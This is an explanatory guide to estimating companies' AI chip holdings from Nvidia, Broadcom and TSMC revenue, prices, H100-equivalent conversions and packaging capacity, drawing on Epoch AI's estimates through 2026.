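# How to estimate a company's AI chip holdings from production figures and order reports

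## What does a claim about a company's GPU holdings assert?

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia, the largest seller. Google designs the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), and Amazon designs Trainium. The biggest buyers hold hundreds of thousands or millions of these chips but rarely publish a count. Outsiders therefore estimate the number, mostly from chipmakers' sales, factory capacity and reported orders, and then check it against the buyer's spending and electricity use.

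A short claim such as "Company X has 100,000 GPUs" can be true under one reading and false under another, so anyone checking it has to choose a reading before doing any arithmetic. X may have ordered 100,000 chips and received 30,000. It may run 100,000 chips that belong to Microsoft. The figure may count pieces of silicon, with two in each of 50,000 finished chips. It may also be a conversion, in which a smaller number of newer chips has the same total rated speed as 100,000 older ones.

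### From wafer to working chip

Nvidia owns no chip factories. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), TSMC (the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company) and Samsung produce its silicon wafers, while SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply memory. Each wafer carries many copies of a processor, and each copy, once cut from the wafer, is called a die. CoWoS, TSMC's advanced packaging process, joins one or more dies to stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a package, which is what most people picture as "a chip". Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai and Wistron assemble and test the final products. Servers are then shipped to a data centre, where technicians connect them to power, cooling and a network.

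A count of ordered chips can include chips that have not been made yet. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, an Nvidia model from 2024, by January 2026, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington. Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 in stock. It made roughly 250,000 more by early March, then reportedly stopped while it waited for Beijing to approve the imports. That gave Nvidia fewer than half the chips it needed to fill the orders.

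Chips that have been produced may also still be unsold. Nvidia (2026) reported in its quarterly filing that it held $31.6 billion of inventory on 26 July 2026, against a cost of revenue of $24.1 billion for that 13-week quarter. The inventory equals about 17 weeks of goods at cost, though it includes parts and half-finished products as well as chips ready to ship.

The word "sold" causes the most trouble, because the buyer in Nvidia's books is often not the company that will run the chip. Nvidia lists distributors, server makers and system integrators as direct customers, along with cloud companies and AI developers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, bases its estimates of AI chip sales and ownership mainly on the revenue that chipmakers recognise when they deliver to their direct customers. Its totals exclude Nvidia's unsold stock but can include chips that are still at a server maker.

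Delivery to the final owner comes next, and companies describe it loosely. Amazon said in February 2026 that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed", which Epoch AI pointed out could mean either delivered or already operating. Amazon also said that customers had taken up all of the capacity, which suggests the chips were operating.

Installation takes weeks or months more. CoreWeave, a neocloud (a smaller cloud company that mainly rents out AI chips), said in May 2025 that about three months passed between receiving hardware and earning money from it, and by late 2025 it had cut that to weeks. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) applies similar lags to worldwide chip sales. Chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s by the end of 2025. The equivalent of about 16 million were running at that date if chips enter service one quarter after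 sale, or about 12 million if they take two quarters.

"In use" can cover an even longer period. Lockwood (2026) notes in *GTC 2026 recap* that Microsoft had its first rack of Nvidia's GB200 chips running in October 2024, but OpenAI, which rents from Microsoft, released no model trained even partly on such racks until December 2025. Lockwood takes this as a sign that new chips need about a year to start earning revenue. That estimate is probably too long, since a rack can run experiments or answer users' queries well before a model trained on it comes out. But the delay does show why a model's release date is a poor guide to when its developer got the chips.

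### What counts as one GPU

Nvidia's Blackwell generation (the B200 and B300) puts two dies in each package. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Lays Out Two-Year AI Roadmap With Beast Rubin GPU, Vera CPU* reports that in March 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the company would start to count each die as a GPU, so the rack for the next generation, Rubin, would be called NVL144. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis pointed out that the new rack would hold 72 packages, the same number as the Blackwell rack called NVL72. The Rubin rack shipped in 2026 under the name NVL72, according to Nvidia's results of 17 November. Documents from 2025 and 2026 can therefore give GPU counts for the same machine that differ by a factor of two. Huang's figure of six million Blackwell GPUs, from late 2025, counted dies and so corresponds to three million packages.

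The name GB200 is similarly ambiguous. Nvidia uses it for a "superchip" that joins two Blackwell GPUs to one ordinary processor, but people also use it for each of the GPUs inside. "100,000 GB200s" may mean 100,000 GPU packages or, if it counts superchips, 200,000 packages containing 400,000 dies. Packages are the safest unit for an estimate, because published prices per GPU nearly always refer to them.

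Even a clean count of packages says little until the model is known. The H20, which Nvidia built for China under US export rules, belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H100 but is far slower. To put mixed fleets on one scale, analysts use H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the rule: divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiply by the number of chips. A TPUv7 comes out at about 2.3 and a Trainium2 at about two thirds. Take an invented company with 100,000 H100s, 150,000 Trainium2s and 50,000 TPUv7s:

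100,000 × 1 + 150,000 × 2/3 + 50,000 × 2.3 = 315,000 H100e

A company might own 300,000 chips, a third of them H100s, with combined computing power equal to 315,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). A news report that the company owns "315,000 H100s" would be wrong about both the chip model and the number of chips. Converted the same way, Amazon's 1.4 million Trainium2s come to roughly 930,000 H100e.

H100e measures rated speed, and Epoch AI calls it an imperfect proxy. Real speed also depends on memory, the links between chips and software. For example, the H200 counts as one H100e because its rated speed is almost the same as the H100's, but it is better for running large models because it has 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80. H100e works well for adding up fleets and tracking growth, but it is much weaker evidence that one company's 300,000 H100e will outperform another's 280,000.

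### Whose chips are they?

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Google and Meta own very large fleets, but their AI labs get only part of that hardware. The table gives estimates from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) of computing power in use at the end of 2025, with 90% intervals, alongside the main owners of the hardware.

| Lab | In use, December 2025 (H100e) | 90% interval | Main owners of the hardware |
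| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

The intervals are wide because developers rarely disclose which chips they have, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) infers much of the total from electrical power and spending. For Google and Meta, the estimates also depend on how the parent company divides its chips. Google owned roughly five million H100e at the end of 2025, some of it not yet running. About half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, and some of the rest runs search, advertising and recommendations. Attributing all five million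 to DeepMind would be about three times too high. Counting only owned chips would leave OpenAI with almost none, though it may well have had more computing power available than any other lab.

Renting also lets two companies "have" the same chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, which has about 300,000 H100e. Those chips count towards both what SpaceX owns and what Anthropic uses, so adding the two figures together would count them twice.

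Legal ownership can be less clear than this. Developers and outside investors co-own some data centres through joint ventures, as they will with Meta's planned Hyperion site. Epoch AI informally assigns the chips in such data centres to the technology company. This suits a study of who controls computing power, but it would mislead anyone trying to reconstruct a balance sheet.

### Stocks, purchases and fiscal years

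"X has 100,000 GPUs" describes a stock, while "X bought 100,000 GPUs last year" describes a flow. The two are easy to confuse for AI chips because holdings are growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock, measured in H100e, tripled during 2025. A company growing at that pace would have bought about two thirds of its year-end holdings that year, so its purchases could be mistaken for its total holdings even though they leave out a third of the chips.

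A year in such a claim may be a calendar year or Nvidia's fiscal year, which ends on the last Sunday in January and is numbered by the calendar year in which it ends. Fiscal 2026 ended on 25 January 2026, so eleven of its twelve months were in 2025. Nvidia (2026) announced in February that fiscal 2026 revenue was $215.9 billion. Fiscal 2027 lies mostly in calendar 2026. Revenue was $177.8 billion in its first half and $115.8 billion in its third quarter. Adding the forecast of about $130 billion for the last quarter in Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) brings the total to about $424 billion. Someone who takes "fiscal 2026" for the calendar year 2026 will therefore understate that year's sales by about half.

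Fiscal 2027 also has 53 weeks, and the extra week falls in the last quarter. At an even rate of sales, that week adds about $9 billion to the total even though weekly sales haven't grown.

To convert fiscal quarters to calendar quarters, Epoch AI assumes a constant rate of sales within each period. July to September 2026, for instance, contains 26 days of Nvidia's second fiscal quarter and 66 days of its third, and each of those quarters lasted 91 days:

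26/91 × $96.2 billion + 66/91 × $115.8 billion ≈ $111.5 billion

The method is slightly off when sales are rising, because more of each quarter's revenue comes near the end of the quarter. Other suppliers also use different fiscal calendars. Broadcom, which sells Google its TPUs, ended its 2025 fiscal year on 2 November 2025, so a table that adds up every supplier's "fourth quarter" without converting the dates combines revenue from different months.

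### Who needs the number

Forecasters of AI progress care about which chips are in operation and which lab can use them, because computing power limits how much research a lab can do, how large a model it can train and how many users it can serve. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Whether that growth can continue depends partly on how much of the world's supply other companies already hold.

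Export-control officials care more about where chips are and who has them. A sales ledger lists the buyer, but the chips may be somewhere else. In November 2026, lawmakers and states were asking whether Nvidia had skirted the export rules, according to CBS News' *A look at the investigations involving Nvidia, Jensen Huang and Megaspeed* (2026). Megaspeed is a Singapore-based Nvidia customer suspected of evading the controls. Officials also need an estimate of total output, because US policy on selling the H200 to China requires a showing that the exports will not reduce the capacity available to American customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*.

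An investor may care less about how many chips a start-up holds than about who paid for them, because investors want to know whether Nvidia's sales will last. Nvidia has helped AI start-ups borrow money for its chips. In *With Jensen Huang back as CEO, Nvidia's SEC probe puts CFO Colette*, Estrada (2026) cites Kathryn Harrigan of Columbia Business School, who said this makes the underlying demand harder to assess. Estrada also reports that the US Securities and Exchange Commission is investigating Nvidia's accounting.

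### The basic identity

For chips that a company owns, the estimate rests on two lines of arithmetic:

holdings = past purchases − retirements

purchases in a year = total output that year × the buyer's share

The output figure and the company's share must refer to the same chips, at the same stage and over the same months. Multiplying TSMC's production by a company's share of Nvidia's deliveries does not give a meaningful estimate. The chips a company has available for use are those it owns, plus those it rents from others, minus those it rents out.

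Suppose a chipmaker delivers one million, two million and four million chips in three successive years, and a buyer takes 5%, 5% and 10% of them. The buyer has purchased 50,000, 100,000 and 400,000 chips, for a total of 550,000. If it has since scrapped half of the first year's chips, it holds 525,000. Ignoring the scrapped chips would overstate its holdings by only 25,000. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its totals because chips probably last three to six years and most of the stock is younger than that. The estimate is far more sensitive to the buyer's share. If the buyer had taken 7% of the third year's output instead of 10%, it would hold 120,000 fewer chips.

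## How many AI chips are sold in a year?

Nvidia publishes its revenue every quarter but rarely says how many chips it sold, so outsiders estimate its output by dividing revenue by price. Nvidia sells several generations at once, at very different prices, and each one needs its own calculation:

units of a generation = chip revenue × that generation's share ÷ its average selling price

The average selling price is the maker's revenue from a chip divided by the number it sold, so it already reflects discounts.

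Blackwell's first quarter of large sales makes a simple example. Nvidia took in $11 billion from Blackwell in the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which puts the price of a B200 at about $37,000:

$11 billion ÷ $37,000 ≈ 297,000 packages

Of that quarter's 91 days, 65 fell in 2024, so about 212,000 of the packages belong to 2024. Epoch AI's full model has 201,000.

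### Finding the chip revenue

Nvidia's Data Center division sells AI chips and the switches and cables that connect them. For most of the period Nvidia reported the two separately, as "compute" and "networking", and Epoch AI's model uses only the compute part.

| Nvidia fiscal year | Data centre revenue | Compute revenue | Compute share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 (to January 2023) | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion | 75% (assumed) |
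| 2024 (to January 2024) | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion | 82% |
| 2025 (to January 2025) | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion | 89% |
| 2026, first three quarters (to October 2025) | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion | 84% |

Compute revenue still includes software and cloud services, which brought in about $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion total in 2024. Epoch AI therefore treats 95–99% of compute revenue as hardware.

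Servers complicate the estimate more. A complete server with eight H100s costs about 38% more than the eight GPUs alone, and when Nvidia sells the whole machine, much of the extra counts as compute revenue. But most buyers get their servers from other companies, such as Dell and Supermicro. One estimate from 2023 put Nvidia's own servers at about 20% of its data centre revenue, so the parts other than GPUs would be less than 10% of that revenue. Epoch AI accounts for these parts by setting its price ranges a little higher and wider, rather than by subtracting their revenue. Its "price" for a chip is therefore the compute revenue that Nvidia earns per chip.

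### Dividing it among the generations

Nvidia gives no regular breakdown by model, but its executives often give details of the mix when they present results. In the quarter to April 2025 they put Blackwell at nearly 70% of compute revenue. Sales of the H20, the slower chip for China, were $4.6 billion that quarter, or about 13%. That left 15–20% for the H100 and H200. By October 2025 the B300 made up two thirds of Blackwell sales. Epoch AI fills the remaining gaps with judgement and groups some models, counting H200s as H100s and the weaker B100 as a B200.

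These are shares of revenue, and shares of units can be very different. The H20 brought in around 13% of Nvidia's chip revenue in 2024, but because it cost less than half as much as an H100, it made up a quarter of the units, about 960,000 out of 3.84 million. Multiplying Nvidia's total unit sales by China's share of revenue therefore gives only about half the number of chips sold to China.

### Setting the prices

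Prices are the weakest input, because Nvidia publishes no price list and large buyers negotiate. Epoch AI uses these ranges:

| Chip | Year of sale | Price range | Middle of range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H100 and H200 | 2023 | $27,000–35,000 | $30,700 |
| H100 and H200 | 2024 | $25,000–32,000 | $28,200 |
| H100 and H200 | 2025 | $22,000–30,000 | $25,600 |
| H20 | 2024 | $10,000–15,000 | $12,200 |
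| H20 | 2025 | $10,000–13,000 | $11,400 |
| B200 | 2024–25 | $33,000–42,000 | $37,000 |
| B300 | 2025 | $38,000–49,000 | $43,000 |

Press reports of H100 prices range from $20,000 to $40,000, partly because some give the price of a GPU alone and others give an eighth of the price of an eight-GPU server. SemiAnalysis estimated in May 2023 that the GPUs in such a server cost about $24,000 each, while the whole server cost about $34,000 per GPU. In September 2024 it told the *Financial Times* that Nvidia had cut the H100's price to $20,000–23,000. Epoch AI's range for 2024 is higher, to allow for server revenue and for the H200, whose extra memory adds about $1,000 to its production cost. If Nvidia kept its usual 75% gross margin on that memory, the price would rise by $1,000 ÷ (1 − 0.75), or $4,000.

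Three kinds of evidence on the B200's price don't quite agree. Huang said in March 2024 that it would cost $30,000–40,000. Epoch AI's production cost estimate of $6,400 implies a price of $25,600–32,000 at a margin of 75–80%. Rack prices suggest a higher figure. SemiAnalysis put a rack of 72 GPUs at $3.2–3.5 million, or $44,000–49,000 per GPU, and the bank HSBC put it at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per GPU. But those prices include networking gear, which Nvidia books separately, and sometimes parts made by other companies. Epoch AI settled on $33,000–42,000, and calls the width of the range "somewhat unprincipled". It then added 10–20% for the B300, mainly because of its extra memory.

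The price of one model can also change from year to year. Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, does publish unit sales. Its figures imply that the average price of its main AI chip rose 26% between 2024 and 2025, after it began selling to new buyers as well as to a customer that had probably received a steep discount.

### Testing the model against Nvidia's own count

In October 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang disclosed totals that can be compared directly with Epoch AI's model. He said Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper GPUs, for $100 billion, and shipped "6 million" Blackwell GPUs. He was counting dies, and each Blackwell package contains two, so the Blackwell total is 3 million packages. Both figures exclude China. For the same period, Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million Hoppers and 2.54 million Blackwell packages.

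The Hopper counts differ by only 8%, which could be rounding, but the revenue behind them differs by more. Huang's figures imply $25,000 per GPU. Multiplying Epoch AI's estimate of the Hopper share by compute revenue gives about $126 billion, or roughly $30,000 per GPU. If the revenue was $126 billion, the lower count and the lower price can't both be right, because at $25,000 each Nvidia would have sold five million Hoppers, which is too many to round down to four million.

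Several things could account for the extra $26 billion. Some of it may be revenue from server parts or software. Some may come from the L40, a cheaper data centre GPU that the model leaves out, so its revenue is counted in the Hopper total. But an analyst forecast L40 sales of $2–3 billion for 2023, so the L40 can't explain much of the difference. Epoch AI may also have assigned too little revenue to the older A100 or to Blackwell. The $100 billion figure may also be imprecise, since it is such a round number.

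The close match on Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit. According to its *Changelog*, staff found a bug in January 2026 that had made the model use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. Fixing it pushed the H100 and H200 count above Nvidia's disclosure. Staff then raised their price assumptions, which brought the total back almost to where it had been. Adjusting a model to good evidence is reasonable, but the same disclosure can't then serve as an independent check on the Hopper prices.

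Blackwell is the better test, and the model's estimate for it is 15% low. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, since 2.54 million packages contain only 5.1 million dies, and the chief executive of a listed company would be more likely to round down than up. The model's Blackwell revenue is about $100 billion, or roughly $39,000 per package. Spreading that revenue over three million packages gives an average of $33,000, which is at the very bottom of the B200's price range and below the B300's. The true average could be that low if many customers bought plain B200s or B100s, since the model prices every chip as part of the more expensive GB200 and GB300 systems.

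The two errors might be connected. Moving $18 billion of revenue from Hopper to Blackwell would give three million Blackwells at the model's own price and leave $108 billion for Hopper, or four million GPUs at $27,000 each. But Nvidia's remarks about the 2025 mix are fairly specific and leave limited room for a shift of that size. Until someone resolves the gap, it seems fair to allow for an error of about 15% in the estimate for a whole generation.

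### Yearly totals, 2023 to 2025

The table adds up Epoch AI's quarterly estimates from January 2026, except in the Amazon row, which uses the count Epoch AI adopted that March after Amazon disclosed one.

| Packages sold | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | 1.29 million | 3.84 million | 3.58 million (to 26 October) |
| Google TPU | 1.02 million | 2.19 million | 2.35 million (to 2 November) |
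| Amazon Trainium2 | – | 0.3 million | 1.1 million |
| AMD Instinct | no estimate | 0.48 million | 0.31 million (to September) |
| Huawei Ascend | no estimate | 0.45 million | 0.80 million |

The 2025 column is missing the end of the year, which has to be estimated before comparing it with 2024. In the model, Nvidia sold about 300,000 packages in the first 26 days of October. At that pace, it would sell another 760,000 in the remaining 66 days of the year. Nvidia's revenue was about 19% higher in its next fiscal quarter, and raising the pace by the same percentage gives 910,000 instead. Nvidia's total for 2025 is therefore about 4.3–4.5 million. Extending the TPU row in the same way gives roughly 2.9 million. With AMD's last quarter also filled in, the five makers sold close to ten million packages in 2025, compared with a little over seven million in 2024.

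Nvidia's unit sales grew by only 12–17% in 2025, but the computing power it sold at least doubled. A Blackwell package counts as about 2.5 H100s, and by late October Nvidia had already sold 6.7 million H100-equivalents that year, compared with 3.3 million in all of 2024. A projection of a buyer's holdings from growth in "GPUs" therefore depends on whether the source means units or computing power.

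For a single chip in a single quarter, most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals extend from the central estimate by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Nvidia's are narrower. Epoch AI estimates 541,000 B300 packages for the third quarter of 2025, with an interval of 461,000–638,000. Adding quarters together reduces the percentage error less than it would if the quarterly errors were independent, because every quarter's estimate uses the same price assumption. If the assumed price of $43,000 for a B300 is too high, the B300 count will be too low in every quarter.

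Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia GPU shipments totaled 3.76m in 2023* (2024) describes a market study that counted 3.76 million GPUs, almost three times Epoch AI's total. Dividing Nvidia's $38.9 billion of compute revenue for fiscal 2024 by that count gives about $10,300 per GPU, a third of what an H100 cost, so the study must have included many cheaper data centre cards. Both counts may be right, but only Epoch AI's is useful for estimating a company's stock of H100s.

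The same division casts doubt on a widely repeated figure from the research firm Omdia. PC Gamer's *Nvidia sells half a million AI chips* (2023) reported Omdia's estimate that Nvidia sold 500,000 H100s in a quarter when it took in $14.5 billion. If compute was 82% of that revenue and H100s were 80% of compute, buyers paid about $19,000 per H100 during a severe shortage, well below any price Epoch AI found for 2023. Epoch AI estimates sales of 260,000 H100s for July to September of that year and 422,000 for October to December.

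These totals exclude unsold stock. At the end of January 2026, Nvidia held $8.8 billion of finished goods, valued at cost, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for a separate dataset on chip components. If AI GPUs made up three quarters of that, and each cost about as much to make as a B200, Nvidia had very roughly a million finished packages in stock. The reported 700,000 H200s waiting for Chinese buyers would account for most of them. A production estimate for 2025 should therefore be higher than a sales estimate, even if both are correct.

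### A quarter of 2026

Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* reports data centre revenue of $89.0 billion for the quarter to 26 July 2026. It's a convenient quarter to estimate because almost everything was Blackwell. Hopper sales to China were less than 1% of data centre revenue, and Nvidia had not yet recognised any Rubin sales. One thing is harder than before, though: Nvidia now divides data centre revenue by type of customer and no longer separates compute from networking. The estimate has to assume a split. Taking 80% for compute, and 97% of that for hardware, gives:

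$89.0 billion × 0.80 × 0.97 ≈ $69.1 billion

$69.1 billion ÷ $43,000 ≈ 1.6 million packages

The table shows how the answer changes with the price and with the compute share.

| Assumed price | Compute 75% | Compute 80% | Compute 85% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $25,000 (a Hopper in 2025) | 2.6 million | 2.8 million | 2.9 million |
| $38,000 | 1.7 million | 1.8 million | 1.9 million |
| $43,000 | 1.5 million | 1.6 million | 1.7 million |
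| $49,000 | 1.3 million | 1.4 million | 1.5 million |

The estimate ranges from 1.3 million to 1.9 million chips across the B300's price range. Price affects the estimate about twice as much as the compute share does. Using the old Hopper price would overstate the count by about 70%.

If the model undercounted Blackwells in 2025 because its prices were too high, the same correction lowers the price from $43,000 to about $36,000 and raises the estimate to 1.9 million. But memory became more expensive in 2026, and Nvidia's gross margin stayed at 75%, which suggests that it passed the extra cost on to its customers. A B300 may therefore have sold for more in mid-2026 than the top of any price range from 2025, which would lower the estimate.

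The same method gives a rough total for 2026. Nvidia reports data centre revenue of $75.2 billion in the quarter to April, $89.0 billion in the quarter to July and $107.6 billion in the quarter to October. At $43,000 per package, those three quarters come to 4.9 million packages in 273 days, or about 6.6 million over a full year at the same pace. Across the B300's price range, the yearly figure is 5.8–7.4 million.

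### Why old prices overcount new chips

Rubin began shipping during the October quarter, so part of that $107.6 billion came from chips with no established price. The best public hint about what Nvidia's newer systems will cost comes from a site in Ohio. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of obligations connected with the PORTS-Pike campus, where OpenAI will lease data centres filled only with Nvidia equipment. Each generation of equipment there, Nvidia said, could mean about 1.5 million GPUs, or $150–200 billion of revenue for Nvidia:

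$150 billion ÷ 1.5 million = $100,000 per GPU

$200 billion ÷ 1.5 million ≈ $133,000 per GPU

These figures cover everything Nvidia sells into the building, including networking, so they aren't chip prices. The fair comparison is with Nvidia's total data centre revenue per GPU, which was about $55,000 in the quarter to July 2026 ($89.0 billion ÷ 1.6 million GPUs). Nvidia expects roughly twice as much per GPU from PORTS-Pike.

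Suppose someone tried to estimate the number of GPUs at OpenAI's site knowing only that it would bring Nvidia $175 billion, the middle of the range. They would get seven million GPUs at the H100's price of $25,000, or 4.1 million at the B300's price of $43,000. Removing networking and software first, as the method requires, lowers the B300 estimate to 3.2 million, still more than double Nvidia's own figure.

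The PORTS-Pike figures are a forecast, and Nvidia doesn't expect the project's first data centre to be ready until fiscal 2029, which begins in early 2028. The chips there may well be from a later, more expensive generation than the Rubins Nvidia shipped in 2026. So $100,000 is a poor estimate of a Rubin's price today, though it does show that prices are rising.

Even a modest share of Rubin sales lowers the count. The October quarter's $107.6 billion works out to 1.94 million packages if all were B300s. If a fifth of the chip revenue came from Rubins at $85,000 each (a price invented for illustration), the total would be about 1.75 million, or 10% lower. The error will grow as Rubin replaces Blackwell, until someone finds a reliable price for Rubin.

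### Counting Google's TPUs

Google buys its finished TPUs from Broadcom, which handles the physical design and orders production from TSMC. Google doesn't report what it pays, so the estimate starts from Broadcom's accounts. This requires two extra steps: finding Google's share of Broadcom's revenue and estimating the price of a TPU from its production cost.

Broadcom reported $12.2 billion of AI chip revenue for its 2024 fiscal year. Its executives said custom AI processors, which Broadcom calls XPUs, made up about 65–70% of that revenue, and networking chips the rest. That gives $8–8.5 billion for processors, and the main customers were Google and Meta. Meta's spending is public because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. Epoch AI subtracts Meta's $987 million to get about $7–7.5 billion for Google.

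For 2025, the calculation is $20 billion × 65% = $13 billion for processors. Google's share of that was probably about 90%, or roughly $12 billion. As a check, Google's capital spending rose about 75% that year. If its spending on TPUs rose by the same percentage, it came to $12–13 billion.

The price comes from adding up the cost of the processor die, the memory, the packaging, and the remaining parts and testing, and then allowing for Broadcom's profit:

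price = production cost ÷ (1 − gross margin)

At a 60% margin, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 sells for $2,500. The margin is a share of the selling price, so adding 60% to the cost, which gives $1,600, is a mistake. Epoch AI allows a margin of 50–65%, and moving from the low end to the high end raises the price by 43%.

The evidence for that range is mostly hints from earnings calls. Tan said in early 2024 that custom chips could earn margins close to Broadcom's overall margin, then around 75%. In 2025 Broadcom said repeatedly that margins on custom chips were lower than in the rest of the business, and the bank UBS estimated them at 55%. Tan later rejected a suggestion that they were 45–50%.

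Using these margins, Epoch AI estimates a median price of $4,100 for the TPU v6e, the model that dominated 2025, and $12,000 for the much larger v7. Outside estimates closely match the v6e figure and range from $8,000 to $13,000 for the v7.

The number of chips therefore depends heavily on which model Google was buying. Twelve billion dollars buys 2.9 million v6es or one million v7s. Google switches production between generations abruptly, so an error of a few months in the switch date assigns many chips to the wrong model. When Epoch AI revised its dates and margins in January 2026, its estimate of total TPU computing power rose by 36%, while its estimate of the number of units rose by only about 5%. Under this method, the estimated total number of TPUs is thus fairly stable, although the split between models can change a lot.

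The latest figures allow one more test. Broadcom's AI chip revenue was $16.7 billion in its quarter to early August 2026, and it forecast $21.7 billion for the next, as Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026) reported. Weighting the two quarters by days gives about $20.1 billion for July to September. If 65% of that was for processors, and Google's share was the 78% that HSBC had forecast for 2026, then at $12,000 each:

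$20.1 billion × 0.65 × 0.78 ÷ $12,000 ≈ 850,000 TPUs

Epoch AI's *AI chips* page gives the actual figure as roughly 800,000, up about 65% from the previous quarter. The agreement is partly luck, because neither percentage is a reported figure for that quarter and Google was already moving to newer chips whose price may differ.

Google's share is now the hardest part to estimate. Broadcom has begun shipping OpenAI's first chip as well as Google's new TPU 8i, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Broadcom also told investors that it would start shipping to two more customers in late 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Treating all of Broadcom's custom processors as TPUs would have overstated Google's 2024 spending by about 14%. For July to September 2026, the same assumption would give 1.09 million TPUs, about 36% more than Epoch AI's estimate.

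## What limits how many chips can be made?

Factory capacity gives a second route to a production total, and it works even for a maker that publishes no chip revenue. A leading AI chip can't ship without processor dies, CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so output can't exceed the lowest of three ceilings:

output ≤ the smallest of (chips the wafers allow, chips the packaging allows, chips the memory allows)

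This limits production rather than sales, but a sales estimate that stays above the limit year after year contains an error.

### Packaging

In CoWoS, the dies and memory stacks sit side by side on a base layer that carries the wiring between them. TSMC makes these base layers on 12-inch wafers, which are separate from the wafers that hold the processors. Analysts therefore state packaging capacity in wafers per month:

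packages per month = packaging wafers per month × packages per wafer × yield

Yield is the share of packages that work. For CoWoS, it is above 98%, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026).

Neither TSMC nor the chip designers disclose the number of packages per wafer, but the chip's size allows a fair estimate. TechInsights (2025) examined a B200 and found eight memory stacks and two dies, each about as large as chipmaking equipment can print. Dies that big cover roughly 800 square millimetres each, and a memory stack covers about 110. With gaps, the package needs about 2,700 square millimetres, or a square 52 millimetres on a side. A 12-inch wafer has 26 times that area, but only about 16 of these squares fit on it because it is round.

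TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity either. Epoch AI uses analysts' figures for the end of each year: 13,000–16,000 wafers a month in 2023, 35,000–40,000 in 2024 and 65,000–75,000 in 2025. TrendForce, a market research firm, put Nvidia at over 60% of demand in 2025. At the capacity reached by the end of that year, Nvidia could therefore make:

70,000 × 60% × 16 × 98% ≈ 660,000 Blackwell packages a month

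If 14 packages fit on a wafer, the answer is 580,000, and if 18 fit, it is 740,000.

Multiplying by twelve would give 7.9 million for the year, which is far too high, because TSMC only reached 70,000 wafers a month in December. It began 2025 at about 37,500. If capacity rose steadily, the year's total was about 645,000 wafers, while twelve months at the December rate would be 840,000. Timing lowers the figure a little more. Chips enter packaging about eight weeks before they are sold, so those sold in 2025 used capacity from roughly November 2024 to November 2025. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC could process 580,000–625,000 wafers in that window:

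600,000 × 60% × 16 × 98% ≈ 5.6 million packages

Nvidia's revenue implies that it sold about 4.4 million packages in 2025, 1.2 million below the ceiling of 5.6 million. Unsold stock could explain the gap. Besides roughly one million finished packages, Nvidia held $8.8 billion of half-finished goods at the end of January 2026. If three quarters of those goods were AI GPUs costing $6,400 each, and 70% had already reached packaging (Epoch AI's assumption), they add about 700,000 packages, for a total of 1.7 million. Some of this stock was left over from the year before, so stock grew by less than 1.7 million. The ceiling should also be somewhat higher than 5.6 million, which would widen the gap, because Hoppers are about half the size of a Blackwell and nearly twice as many fit on a wafer.

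The two methods therefore agree fairly well, but they aren't fully independent, because analysts who estimate Nvidia's share of packaging probably start from how many chips they expect Nvidia to sell.

### Packaging in 2026

Forecasts of capacity for the end of 2026 have risen. Epoch AI's model uses 90,000–110,000 wafers a month. In March, Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, gave TSMC's target as 125,000. By June, TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) gave an estimate of 120,000–140,000, plus 50,000–60,000 at outside packaging firms. Even so, supply has stayed short. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*), although the trade publication DIGITIMES had earlier reported that a shortage in 2026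 was fairly unlikely.

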